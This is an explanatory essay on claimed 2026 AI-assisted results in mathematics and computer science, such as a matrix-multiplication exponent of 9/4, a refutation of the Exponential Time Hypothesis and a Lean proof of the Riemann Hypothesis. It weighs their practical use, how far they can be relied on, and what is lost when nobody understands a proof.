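The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices uses n³ multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method, which Chan (2020) reviews in *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication*, splits each matrix into four blocks and needs seven block products instead of eight. It computes each block product the same way, so doubling n requires seven times as many multiplications. Since 2^2.807 is about 7, the total grows like n^2.807. For matrices with 1,024 rows, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives 1,073,741,824 multiplications for the school method and 282,475,249 for Strassen's.

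Researchers write ω for the smallest exponent that any method can approach. By 2024 they had shown that ω is at most about 2.371, and they knew it is at least 2 because the answer has n² entries. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* reports that OpenAI claimed an upper bound of 2.25 for matrices of complex numbers in a manuscript of 2 October 2026, part of that month's large release. On 24 November OpenAI claimed that no method can do better, which would make ω exactly 2.25.

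The November claim is that any matrix multiplication method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions aren't counted. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) outlines the proof, which is by contradiction and uses the task of testing several separate lists for repeated entries. A matrix multiplication method with an exponent below 9/4 would let us shrink the arithmetic circuits for this task below a size already proved necessary.

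The Lean version covers only methods that don't use division, and nobody had announced an independent expert review when the preprint appeared. Dir.bg reports that OpenAI's documentation also describes formal work on the exponent and related results. Specialists still need to read the statements and definitions for both parts of the claim.

Even if the lower bound is right, it leaves plenty of room for improvement at ordinary sizes. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the bound is about 3 million multiplications, and Strassen's method uses about 95 times as many. For matrices with up to 16 rows, the bound of n^(9/4)/2 is no larger than n². The result therefore gives engineers no reason to stop looking for a faster way to multiply matrices of a given size. It matters more to theorists who hoped to bring the exponent down to 2.

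### When a better exponent pays off

An exponent describes growth and leaves out constant factors. As IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* explains, ω = 9/4 means that for every exponent X above 9/4, some method takes at most C × n^X steps once n is large enough. The constant C can depend on X and can become enormous as X approaches 9/4.

Suppose the new method takes a million times as many steps as Strassen's would if both exponents were the same. It is faster only when

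10⁶ × n^2.25 < n^2.807,

which means n^0.557 > 10⁶, or n > 10^(6/0.557). That is about 6 × 10¹⁰ rows. At this size, even a computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need about 50,000 years with either method. For a matrix with 10,000 rows, the new method would be about 5,900 times slower than Strassen's.

The million is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Constant compared with Strassen's | Rows needed before the new method wins | Memory for one matrix at 8 bytes an entry |
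|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 62 | about 31 kilobytes |
| 1,000 | about 241,000 | about 470 gigabytes |
| 1,000,000 | about 6 × 10¹⁰ | nearly 30 billion terabytes |

With a constant of 1,000, the method might interest a few users of very large computers, as long as moving the data didn't cancel the gain. Large constants are common because of how researchers find these methods. According to Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024), a fast method for small matrices also gives one for larger matrices. But for the best exponents, the "small" matrices are themselves huge, and a matrix smaller than one of these blocks gains nothing. According to thezvi, nobody had yet found a case where the October method was faster in practice.

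If somebody builds a fast version, users won't need to trust the proof. They can check each product with Freivalds's test and time the program themselves. An error in the proof could waste the programmer's time, but it would not put wrong numbers into anybody's calculations.

The October release also includes a faster way to multiply whole numbers. The school method takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a much faster method and conjectured that no method could take fewer than about n log n steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached n log n in 2019, so a further asymptotic improvement contradicts the conjecture. Thezvi calls this probably the most shocking result of the release, but says it is not practical either.

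The possible gain here is small because any method has to read all n digits, so apart from constant factors it can save at most a factor of log n. For numbers with a billion binary digits, log₂ n is about 30, so a new method with a constant 30 times larger would gain nothing even if it removed the logarithm completely. Harvey and van der Hoeven proved their own bound only for numbers with more than 2^(1729¹²) digits, and software still uses older methods. Fewer than half the main results in the October release had Lean proofs, so anyone citing this one should first check whether it has one.

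### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The third claim is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a solution when each clause has at most three alternatives. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods reduce this to roughly 1.31ⁿ, which is still exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that, for some fixed δ > 0, every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. If δ is 0.1, adding ten variables doubles this minimum.

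On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that breaks this limit. It counts all the solutions of a formula whose clauses have a fixed maximum width, and it uses only a moderate amount of memory. A count above zero shows that a solution exists, so the algorithm also decides 3-SAT. The Lean version proves this bound on its running time, apart from a factor that is polynomial in the length of the formula, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*:

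2^(O(n (log log n)² / √(log n)))

The O stands for some fixed multiple of the expression after it. √(log n) grows faster than (log log n)², so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which is enough to refute ETH. OpenAI claims a better bound in its prose manuscript, with log log n in place of (log log n)², but the Lean proof does not cover it. Neither bound is polynomial, so the result does not settle whether P equals NP. Leslie Goldberg of the University of Oxford advised against treating it even as progress towards that question, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026).

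The running-time formula also shows why nobody should expect faster solvers from this algorithm. With the fixed multiple set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent falls below n only when log n exceeds 65,536, because then log log n is 16 and 16² equals √65,536. The algorithm would beat trying every assignment only for formulas with more than 2^65,536 variables, or about 10^19,700. With natural logarithms, the threshold is about 10^2,390. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (Alkan, 2026) relays an outside estimate of 10^2,389, which is almost exactly the same and so was probably calculated with the same assumption. Changing the base of the logarithm only changes the fixed multiple, so both thresholds come from the same theorem. Neither is a real prediction, but both are far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10^80.

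The prose manuscript's better bound could matter in practice if the multiple is small. With binary logarithms and a multiple of 1, the algorithm would do better above 65,536 variables, which is a realistic size. With a multiple of 10, it would do better only above about 10^6,200 variables.

Anthropic published a separate refutation shortly after OpenAI's, with its own Lean files and "Claude (Anthropic)" as the author. Both companies date the discovery to 16 October. Tamindir reports that Anthropic's paper explicitly makes no claim about solving formulas in practice. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every assignment only for formulas with more than 10^10,000 variables.

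By 7 November volunteers had run both Lean proofs through independent checkers, according to Alkan. Neither company had proved that its formal model of a computer matched a standard one, but outside researchers did so in Lean between 2 and 5 November. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT had agreed to organise a public examination but had not given a verdict. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they wrote that their participation should not count as certification. They still have to confirm that the formal statements match the textbook hypothesis and to examine OpenAI's sharper bound.

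Even so, the refutation is very probably right. It could be wrong only if the formal statements from two rival companies both misstated a hypothesis that takes only a few lines, or if several checkers failed on both proofs. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a third, simpler refutation had appeared by 28 November. If specialists can read that one from start to finish, they may never need to study the first two.

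### Universal search

An algorithm can be useless even if its running time grows almost as slowly as possible as the input gets larger. Leonid Levin described such an algorithm in 1973. It works for any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding values that satisfy a formula. It runs every possible program and checks everything they output.

In round k, the method runs each program of ℓ bits for 2^(k−ℓ) steps, so short programs get more time than long ones. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total for the round to at most 2ᵏ steps. Suppose some program of ℓ bits finds a solution in t steps, including the time to check it. It succeeds by the first round in which 2^(k−ℓ) is at least t, and the rounds up to and including that one take fewer than 4 × 2^ℓ × t steps in total.

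The factor 4 × 2^ℓ does not depend on the input, so the running time of Levin's method grows no faster than that of the best program for the problem, even if nobody has discovered that program. If a fast method for finding solutions of formulas exists, we have in a sense been able to run it since 1973. But for a program of only 100 bits, about as much information as 12 letters of text, the factor is about 5 × 10³⁰. Even if that program needed one step, Levin's method could run for tens of trillions of years at a billion steps a second.

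Levin's method needs a way to check each answer. In 2002 Marcus Hutter published an algorithm that avoids this by searching for proofs. It starts with a slow program known to be correct. One part of the algorithm lists all formal proofs and keeps every program that provably gives the same answers as the slow one within a stated time. Another part finds the one with the shortest time limit for the current input, and a third runs it. Apart from the time spent calculating limits and searching for proofs, the algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and speed can be proved.

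The proof search takes the same time for every input, so it counts as a constant. But there are about 10³⁰¹ candidate proofs of 1,000 bits, and a proof about any interesting program would be much longer.

Hutter's algorithm uses proofs to decide which programs to run, and no human has read the proofs or the programs. If the proof rules were sound, its users would have no reason to worry about the answers. An AI system that writes a program and proves it correct in Lean makes the same idea practical by trying likely candidates first, though it usually won't find the best program and doesn't have to.

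### Testing primes with the Riemann Hypothesis

A theorem can also be useful by guaranteeing something about an existing algorithm. The Riemann Hypothesis has an application of this kind in testing whether a number is prime. Some encryption systems build their keys from secret primes of 2,048 binary digits, which are too large to test by dividing by every smaller number.

Gary Miller published a faster test in 1976. To test an odd number n, we write n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd, and choose a number a, called a base. We divide aᵈ by n and keep the remainder, then square it s − 1 times, reducing modulo n each time. The number n passes if the first remainder is 1 or any of the remainders is n − 1. A prime passes for every base it does not divide, because a^(n−1) leaves the remainder 1 by Fermat's little theorem, and modulo a prime only 1 and n − 1 have a square equal to 1.

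For n = 65, n − 1 is 2⁶ × 1. Base 2 gives 2, 4, 16, 61, 16, 61. None of these is 64 and the first is not 1, so 65 is not prime. Base 8 gives 8 and then 64, so 65 passes even though it is 5 × 13. A user therefore needs to know how many bases to try.

For a composite n, the bases that wrongly let it pass a primality test all belong to a set that is closed under multiplication modulo n and omits some possible bases. In 1990, Eric Bach proved that if the Riemann Hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, any such set omits some number no larger than 2(ln n)². Testing that base shows that n is composite. For a 2,048-bit number, ln n is about 1,420, so about 4 million bases are enough. If the hypothesis is true, a number that passes for all of them is certainly prime.

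In 1980 Michael Rabin showed how to test for primality without assuming the hypothesis. An odd composite number passes the test for at most a quarter of all bases, so if we choose 64 bases at random, it passes for all of them with probability at most (1/4)⁶⁴ = 2⁻¹²⁸. If each base takes 2 milliseconds, 64 bases take about an eighth of a second and 4 million take more than two hours.

The bound of 2⁻¹²⁸ applies to the chance that a composite number passes, not the chance that a number that passed is composite. About one in 710 odd numbers of this size is prime, so if we draw candidates at random, the chance that one that passed is composite is at most about 710 × 2⁻¹²⁸, or 2 in 10³⁶. Nobody can be that sure that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct, or that a computer will run for two hours without error. The random test is therefore more reliable in practice, although only the deterministic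 test comes with a guarantee of certainty.

Anyone who relies on Miller's bound also needs to know which theorem the machines accepted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate, as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), mentions only the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge's announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, also claims the generalised version. The version for Dirichlet L-functions is among the five theorems that passed the full Comparator run on the short edition, so the evidence for its proof is just as good, but the reader has to check its statement separately.

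People who want certainty that a particular number is prime already have better methods, which typically produce a certificate of primality within minutes for numbers of this size. The certificate does not depend on the Riemann Hypothesis. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena also found a deterministic polynomial-time test that needs no unproved assumption.

Sometimes a weaker theorem is enough. The October release includes a proof that the zeta function has no zeros in a strip near the edge of the region where they could lie. Thezvi notes that this kind of result lets computers find square roots modulo a prime quickly without random choices. The usual method starts with a number that is not a square modulo the prime. Half the nonzero remainders qualify, so a few random guesses normally find one. The theorem guarantees that a short search through small numbers will also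 find one. Either way, squaring the answer shows whether it is right.

### Results that depended on ETH

Researchers can rarely prove outright that a problem takes a long time to solve. They usually prove a conditional lower bound, showing that the problem is hard if some other problem is. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that hundreds of papers in fields from databases to computational biology rely on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in this way. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimated that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

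One such result concerns colouring the vertices of a graph with three colours so that the ends of every edge differ. A standard translation turns a 3-SAT formula into a graph of proportional size that has such a colouring exactly when the formula has a solution. (A lemma by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane deals with formulas that have far more clauses than variables.) A subexponential method for colouring would therefore give one for 3-SAT. If ETH is true, neither exists.

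If ETH is false, the translation is still correct but no longer shows that colouring is hard. OpenAI's algorithm can colour graphs in subexponential time once the problem is written as a formula. Two true-or-false variables can record each vertex's colour, and clauses with at most four alternatives can require the ends of each edge to have different colours. A graph with N vertices therefore becomes a formula with 2N variables and clauses of fixed width, which the algorithm can handle.

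Other lower bounds that were derived from ETH are no longer proved, but they may still be true. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm could find a tour through all n vertices of a graph in subexponential time, and a method from 1962 takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. The obvious way to write this problem as a formula uses about log n variables to record each vertex's position in the tour, or n log n in all. OpenAI's bound saves less than a factor of log n in the exponent, so solving this formula is slower than using the 1962 method. A faster method may exist, but the refutation doesn't provide one.

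The refutation also affects problems that computers already solve fairly quickly. A stronger hypothesis holds that as clauses get wider, no method can do much better than 2ⁿ. OpenAI's algorithm works for every fixed width, so the stronger hypothesis is also false. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk used that hypothesis to argue that comparing two strings of length n, such as DNA sequences, takes essentially n² steps. Their argument also works from a separate assumption about finding perpendicular vectors, which the refutation leaves open. The refutation therefore doesn't make a biologist's software easier to speed up, but it removes one reason for researchers not to try.

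The three reviewers disagree about how much this will change. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams, who had long doubted ETH, thinks much more efficient ways of computing may now be possible in many areas. Impagliazzo expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field. Both can be right, because someone first has to find algorithms with much smaller constants.

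A new proof can also strengthen conditional results. The October release includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. One problem it affects is dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. A method from 1995 always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. Researchers later showed that if the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee a better percentage unless P equals NP. If the October proof is right, that result no longer depends on the conjecture, and people can stop looking for a better guarantee, though they can still look for methods that do better on the graphs they have.

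### Why a hard lattice problem does not secure a cipher

One of Williams's first questions to OpenAI was whether the ETH result affected encryption. By his account, the company had checked and was reasonably confident that it broke nothing, Tamindir reports. The widely used cipher AES gives good reason to expect this. An attacker can try its 2¹²⁸ possible keys, whereas a formula that describes AES needs thousands of variables for the intermediate values. At that size, the new algorithms are slower than trying every assignment to the variables, which would already take far longer than trying every key. They become faster than trying every assignment only on far larger formulas.

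The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was never a reason to trust ciphers, because a safe cipher needs nearly every key to be hard to find, and ETH is only about worst cases. If ETH is true, some formulas are hard to solve, but the ones we get by choosing random keys might all be easy.

This also limits the value of OpenAI's August theorem about the closest vector problem and of Song's later preprint. Both are about how hard it is, in the worst case, to get within a certain factor of the distance from a target to the nearest point of a grid, or lattice.

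Lattices do have a remarkable advantage over most hard problems. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that for some lattice problems, breaking randomly chosen cases is at least as hard as solving the worst case of a related problem. Cryptographers have built ciphers on results of this kind. But the related problem asks only for a very rough answer, within a factor of about n or more. In 1,000 dimensions, the relevant factors are:

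| Result or use | Factor for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's theorem, n^(1/400) | about 1.02 |
| Song's preprint, nearly n^(1/8) | about 2.4 |
| Limit of what this kind of hardness proof can be expected to reach, √n | about 32 |
| What Ajtai-type arguments need, about n or more | about 1,000 or more |

Getting within a factor of 1,000 of the smallest distance is easier than getting within a factor of 2.4, so the problem might be hard at 2.4 and easy at 1,000. Better theorems of the same type are unlikely to close the gap. Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev showed in 2005 that a "no" answer also has a short certificate once the factor reaches about √n. If approximation within that factor were as hard as every problem in NP, NP and coNP would be equal, which few specialists believe.

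Even a theorem at the right factor would not establish that a particular cipher is secure. The theorems describe how difficulty grows with n, but a cipher uses one particular n. Many practical ciphers also use lattices with extra structure to make the keys shorter, and an attacker might exploit this structure. Designers therefore choose key sizes based on the best attacks they know about and add a margin. People still need to try to break the cipher even if there is a proof of worst-case hardness, whether or not anybody has read it.

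### A rule for deciding when to rely on a result

These cases suggest that a user should first ask whether each answer can be checked with reasonable effort. If it can, as with a new way to multiply matrices, the proof behind the algorithm hardly matters for safety. The user should then measure the speed, set a time limit and keep a fallback.

If the answers cannot be checked, the user has to compare the result with the best fallback. Let p be the probability that relying on the new result leads to a serious error, q the same probability for the fallback, L the loss from such an error, and G the gain from using the new result. Relying on it makes sense if

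(p − q) × L < G.

Suppose a company could save 10,000 euros by relying on an uncheckable result, an error would cost 50 million, and the fallback has almost no risk. The company should go ahead only if p is below 0.02%. The three early withdrawals from the October release already amount to 0.4% of its manuscripts, so a typical proof from that release with no Lean version would not qualify. A Lean theorem might qualify if its statement is familiar and several independent kernels have accepted it. Miller's test with 4 million bases is slower than Rabin's, so G is negative and there is no reason to estimate p.

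The loss L has to include everything that would go wrong at once. If Rabin's test accepts a composite number, one key is weak, but if a million systems rely on the same false theorem, they may all fail together, and replacing the theorem's checker on one of them doesn't help the rest. The loss also grows with the time it takes to notice the error. A scheduling rule that wastes computers shows up in a day's measurements, but an attacker who can read encrypted messages has a strong reason to hide it, so that error may go unnoticed for much longer.

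The rule also sets different standards for reassurance and for warnings. A bank that shortened its keys because an unread theorem ruled out an attack would save a little computing time and risk a great deal. If an unread theorem instead suggested that the attack might work, the bank could reasonably lengthen its keys even while p was still quite high, because doing so would take little extra computing time. A mathematician who uses the Riemann Hypothesis in a proof can take an even easier precaution by naming it as an assumption, so that readers know which results to revisit if it turns out to be false.

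## What is lost when nobody understands a proof

Someone deciding whether to rely on a theorem needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, but doesn't need to know why it is true. Since the four colour theorem was proved in the 1970s, philosophers and mathematicians have argued about what is missing when nobody knows why a theorem is true.

### Surveyability and empirical evidence

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. People who survey a proof can see for themselves that the conclusion follows. Nobody could survey the thousand hours of computing in Appel and Haken's proof, so belief in the theorem depended partly on evidence that the machine and its program had worked. Physicists rely on the same kind of evidence when they trust an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that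 part of mathematics had become empirical.

Tymoczko illustrated this with an imaginary Martian genius called Simon. Simon first proves results that other Martians can follow, and his reputation grows. Later his proofs become too long for anyone else to follow, and the Martians start to accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument. Tymoczko thought appeals to a computer had the same form, although we have better reasons to trust computers. The story partly fits the Riemann proof, but nobody had to accept "Claude says", because Lean's kernel checked every step.

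Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people want proofs to be surveyable so that they can check them. In his view, a proof that is too long to survey is still a proof, and a computer only changes how we check it. He treats the computer as an aid, like pencil and paper.

In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge questioned whether relying on a machine makes knowledge empirical. Anyone working through a long proof relies on memory for the early steps, but "my memory is reliable" is not one of the proof's premises. Burge argued that people are similarly entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true, unless they have a reason to doubt it. They have to see a printout to read it, but in his view what they see is not part of their justification.

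Teller seems right about the word "proof", but Burge's exception for doubt matters more in practice. Lean's soundness bugs in July 2026 gave everyone a reason for doubt, and mathematicians responded by running more checkers and examining the checkers' test records, which is empirical evidence, as Tymoczko would have expected. But confidence in a long human proof also depends partly on evidence about its author and referees, so human and machine proofs differ in how much they rely on empirical evidence, not in whether they do.

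### Trust that comes from readers

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that a theorem becomes reliable because people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it, and any of these activities can expose a mistake. They argued that machine verifications are too long and tedious for anyone to do this with, so people never come to trust them as much.

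Later cases mostly contradict that prediction. Proof assistants confirmed Hales's and Scholze's proofs when human readers could not, and random testing found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages. The Riemann proof convinced Lean's maintainers within a day. Kallel and El Louadi still agree with DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis that unread proofs convince nobody, which is hard to reconcile with these cases.

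However, the social process they described did take place around the checkers. People read Lean's kernel, attacked it, found bugs and wrote competing versions. They also used Mathlib's definitions for years. A proof that nobody reads can be credible if it was checked by a kernel that has survived such scrutiny. A new proof assistant with no users would not deserve the same confidence, and neither would a theorem based on 22 unfamiliar definitions.

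DeMillo and Lipton now also argue that even a flawless machine-checked proof provides only one bit of information, verified or not verified. Miller's primality test requires only that bit about the Riemann Hypothesis, but mathematicians usually want more from a proof.

### Understanding as the aim of mathematics

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields Medal winner William Thurston explained what else mathematicians want. As Collas (2026) recounts in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems. He compared measuring progress by the number of theorems to printing the first 10,000 primes. He also thought people were uneasy about the four colour proof mainly because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, not because they doubted it.

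Thurston had seen how a rapid supply of theorems could harm a field. In the 1970s he proved so many results about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the field and advised students to avoid it, though he did not think he had exhausted the subject. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he spent more time explaining the background, and many other people proved theorems in that area.

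Terence Tao worries about a similar effect from machine proofs. According to DeMillo and Lipton, he warned in October that undigested solutions "contaminate" a subject by discouraging people from looking for other routes.

People who write proofs usually include some things that the logic doesn't need, such as why they chose a strategy, which step was hard, and where else the method might work. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) call this material a penumbra around the deductive core. Experienced readers use it to judge whether an argument "smells" right before they check the details. Klowden and Tao say that an AI system trained only for formal correctness could leave this material out and write "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but teach people little.

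The surrounding ideas also make prose proofs more reliable. One wrong sign can ruin a long calculation, but a reader who understands the strategy can often fix it. In *Discussion*, a thread begun by Buzzard (2025), the mathematician Emily Riehl said that human proofs are more reliable than their text suggests, because readers can often supply missing steps, and a theorem is often true even if its written proof has a mistake.

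Another participant, Eric Vergo, objected that AI systems can keep a record of every failed attempt, which people rarely do. Tao agreed that AlphaEvolve's intermediate attempts had sometimes interested him more than its final results. So the missing insight may sometimes be in an AI lab's files. But OpenAI published summaries of its model's reasoning for very few of its October results.

### Adapting a result and finding its constants

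These are mainly losses to mathematics as a discipline. People who only want to use a result may also need to understand it, especially when their problem changes.

Dijkstra's method can fail for an electric car, because a road that recharges the battery has a negative length. Someone who knows the proof can see which step fails and look for a way to repair it. One way is to measure each road by the energy the car wastes instead of the charge it uses. Suppose a descent releases 10 units of energy and the battery recovers 6. The charge used is −6, but the waste is 4. The two totals differ by the same amount on every route between the same two places, because the difference depends only on the change in height, so the route that wastes the least energy also uses the least charge. Waste is never negative, so Dijkstra's proof applies again, as long as the battery is never too full to recharge.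 Someone who had only a verified program for non-negative lengths would know that its guarantee no longer applied, but not how to restore it.

Understanding a proof also helps people see which assumptions matter. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Euler's relation for solids, that the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 2. A picture frame with mitred corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. One well-known proof removes a face and flattens the rest of the surface onto a plane. A reader can see why this fails for the frame, because the hole in the middle stops the surface from lying flat. A proof assistant would have required a precise definition of a solid from the start, and Lean can flag an assumption that a proof never uses. But if the proof does use an assumption, checking it in Lean does not show whether the theorem needs that assumption.

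Another practical problem is finding the constants. Whether OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm could ever be useful depends on a constant factor in its running time, which the sharper bound does not give. To find it, someone has to follow the proof and track the constants at each step, which may be impossible if a step proves by contradiction that a number exists. Kallel and El Louadi give an example where tracking constants worked: Will Sawin supplied an explicit constant for the unit-distance disproof after mathematicians had rewritten it.

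AI systems can do some of this work. Axiom Math's extension of the Riemann proof, which is still conditional, appeared after only nine days. It covers Dedekind zeta functions, which describe primes in larger number systems. A user who can ask an AI system to adapt a proof loses less by not understanding it, but still has to judge whether the new statement is the right one.

### Maintaining the Moonshine proof

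Formal proofs also need maintenance, because the software and libraries they rely on keep changing. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes a project where maintenance was already difficult. Moonshine is a surprising connection between the classical function j and the Monster, the largest of the 26 exceptional finite simple groups. For example, the number 196,884 appears in the formula for j, and the Monster has a basic representation in 196,883 dimensions, one fewer. The formal theorem concerns an algebra whose symmetries form the Monster and whose dimensions are given by j − 744.

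Guu's team had to combine two large libraries, one about such algebras and the other Axiom Math's formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups. The libraries used different versions of Lean and Mathlib, so the team first had to adapt the algebra library to newer versions. Both libraries also contained the Griess algebra, but in different coordinates, so the team had to prove that the two versions matched and that multiplication worked the same way in both.

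Lean accepts the combined proof, but the proof depends on the team's frozen copy of the first library. That copy won't automatically receive corrections to the original. If the team upgrades, the proof may stop compiling, and somebody has to check that the changed definitions still have the intended meaning.

The kernel can't check whether a definition means what readers think it means. Guu gives the example of a library that defines IsPrime to mean "prime and greater than 3". The library can contain a correct proof that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, but a reader who takes IsPrime to mean "prime" will wrongly apply the theorem to 2 and 3. If other libraries use the definition, the misunderstanding can spread while everything still compiles. Guu calls the backlog of unchecked meanings semantic debt.

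People who understand a library can also notice when its design is poor. In Buzzard's thread, Joseph Myers pointed out that an AI system might write 1,000 tidy proofs from awkward definitions without treating the repeated inconvenience as a reason to change the definitions. Mathlib contributors learn the reasons for its definitions, and much of that knowledge is not in the code.

### Results that people already use unread

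Long before AI, mathematicians used results whose proofs they had not read. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, announced in the early 1980s, was spread over hundreds of papers and more than 10,000 pages. One part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled only in 2004, in a work of more than 1,200 pages. Many people cited the classification during those two decades, though very few had read most of the proof. Now that Axiom Math has formalised the classification, people who cite it have better evidence that it is correct, without having to read more of the proof.

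A referee's approval doesn't mean that somebody checked every line. Klowden and Tao write that papers in some fields often exceed a hundred pages, and that referees check line by line only for the most important results. A proof assistant's kernel checks every step of every proof. If experts have confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, a machine-checked proof is much better evidence of correctness than a referee's approval. Hindustan Times called Lean's check of the Riemann proof as close to confirmation as anyone could offer for now. Referees still have to judge whether a result is new and interesting, and whether readers can learn from it.

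Engineers have even less reason to insist on reading proofs. They routinely use compilers and numerical libraries whose workings they don't know, and they can test the results. They do need somebody who can repair the software when it fails.

### Recovering the argument from the Riemann proof

People may later come to understand a proof that nobody understands today. Mathematicians often start a Lean project with a blueprint, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of the proof. For the Riemann Hypothesis, volunteers had to write the blueprint afterwards.

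The website *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* displays every file and highlights those that seem to contain the steps in Alpöge's timeline. The matches come from a blueprint by the GitHub user jae-63, who searched for names and read parts of the code. Symbols distinguish clear matches from weak ones, and the site describes the blueprint as one reader's interpretation. A classifier assigned the files to areas of mathematics, but its labels agreed with a language model's reading only about half the time. The site is a useful place to start, but it doesn't explain the argument.

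According to Root.cz, Michael Rubinstein's 15-step summary connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and a central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. In a simple version of this idea, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be 0. In a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Rubinstein's summary suggests that the machine proof contains such a connection.

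On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains that Holtz used Sernau's shorter code and Rubinstein's guide, with help from ChatGPT. Holtz samples a weighted count of primes at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. The value at j⁴ gets a weight of 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so the samples represent the whole number line. Holtz shows that even these samples would exceed the proof's upper limit if the hypothesis were false.

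Holtz does not prove the limit itself. The Lean proof does, using a long chain of theta lifts, which transfer information between functions with different kinds of symmetry. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?*, Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length. So twelve days after the release, readers had a short explanation of why the limit implies the hypothesis, but no independently reviewed prose account of why the limit holds.

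Mathematicians have made more progress with an earlier result by Alpöge and Furman, who proved in August 2026, with Claude's help, that slightly more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line. The previous figure was slightly more than 5/12. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, gives a new proof based on older papers by Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu, and asks whether people could have combined those papers' methods 26 years earlier. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites another new proof, by Lamzouri, and a preprint by Knausgård that raises the figure to more than 67.35%.

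Alpöge's later theorem puts all the zeros on the line, but these papers are still useful because they also show that more than two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning not double or higher-order. The Riemann Hypothesis does not imply this. DeMillo and Lipton compare raising such a proportion to computational engineering. The comparison seems unfair, because the theorem covers infinitely many zeros and no computation could check them one by one. The case also shows that a machine-assisted result can attract people to a subject, at least where specialists are already working on it.

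### Whether expert readers are now the scarce resource

Kallel and El Louadi argue that a shortage of qualified readers now limits mathematics more than a shortage of proofs does. The number of results a laboratory can produce depends on its budget and the cost of each result, while the number people can check depends on how many hours specialists have and how long each check takes. OpenAI reported computing costs of less than $2,000 per problem for its August results, although Collas notes that this figure excludes failed attempts and the cost of developing the model.

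At $2,000 each, a million dollars would pay for 500 results. Suppose each formal statement takes a specialist 24 hours to check, and a field has 20 specialists who can each spare 50 hours a year. They could check about 42 statements a year, so checking all 500 would take 12 years. The figures for the specialists are invented, but even if each check took a quarter of the time, the 500 would still take three years.

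Guu reaches a similar conclusion about libraries, which are limited by a shortage of people who can maintain definitions and take responsibility for changes. Collas considers checking correctness less demanding than the rest of the work, which is to place a proof among other results, repair it, teach it and turn it into something people can build on. Laboratories mostly leave this work to researchers without paying for it.

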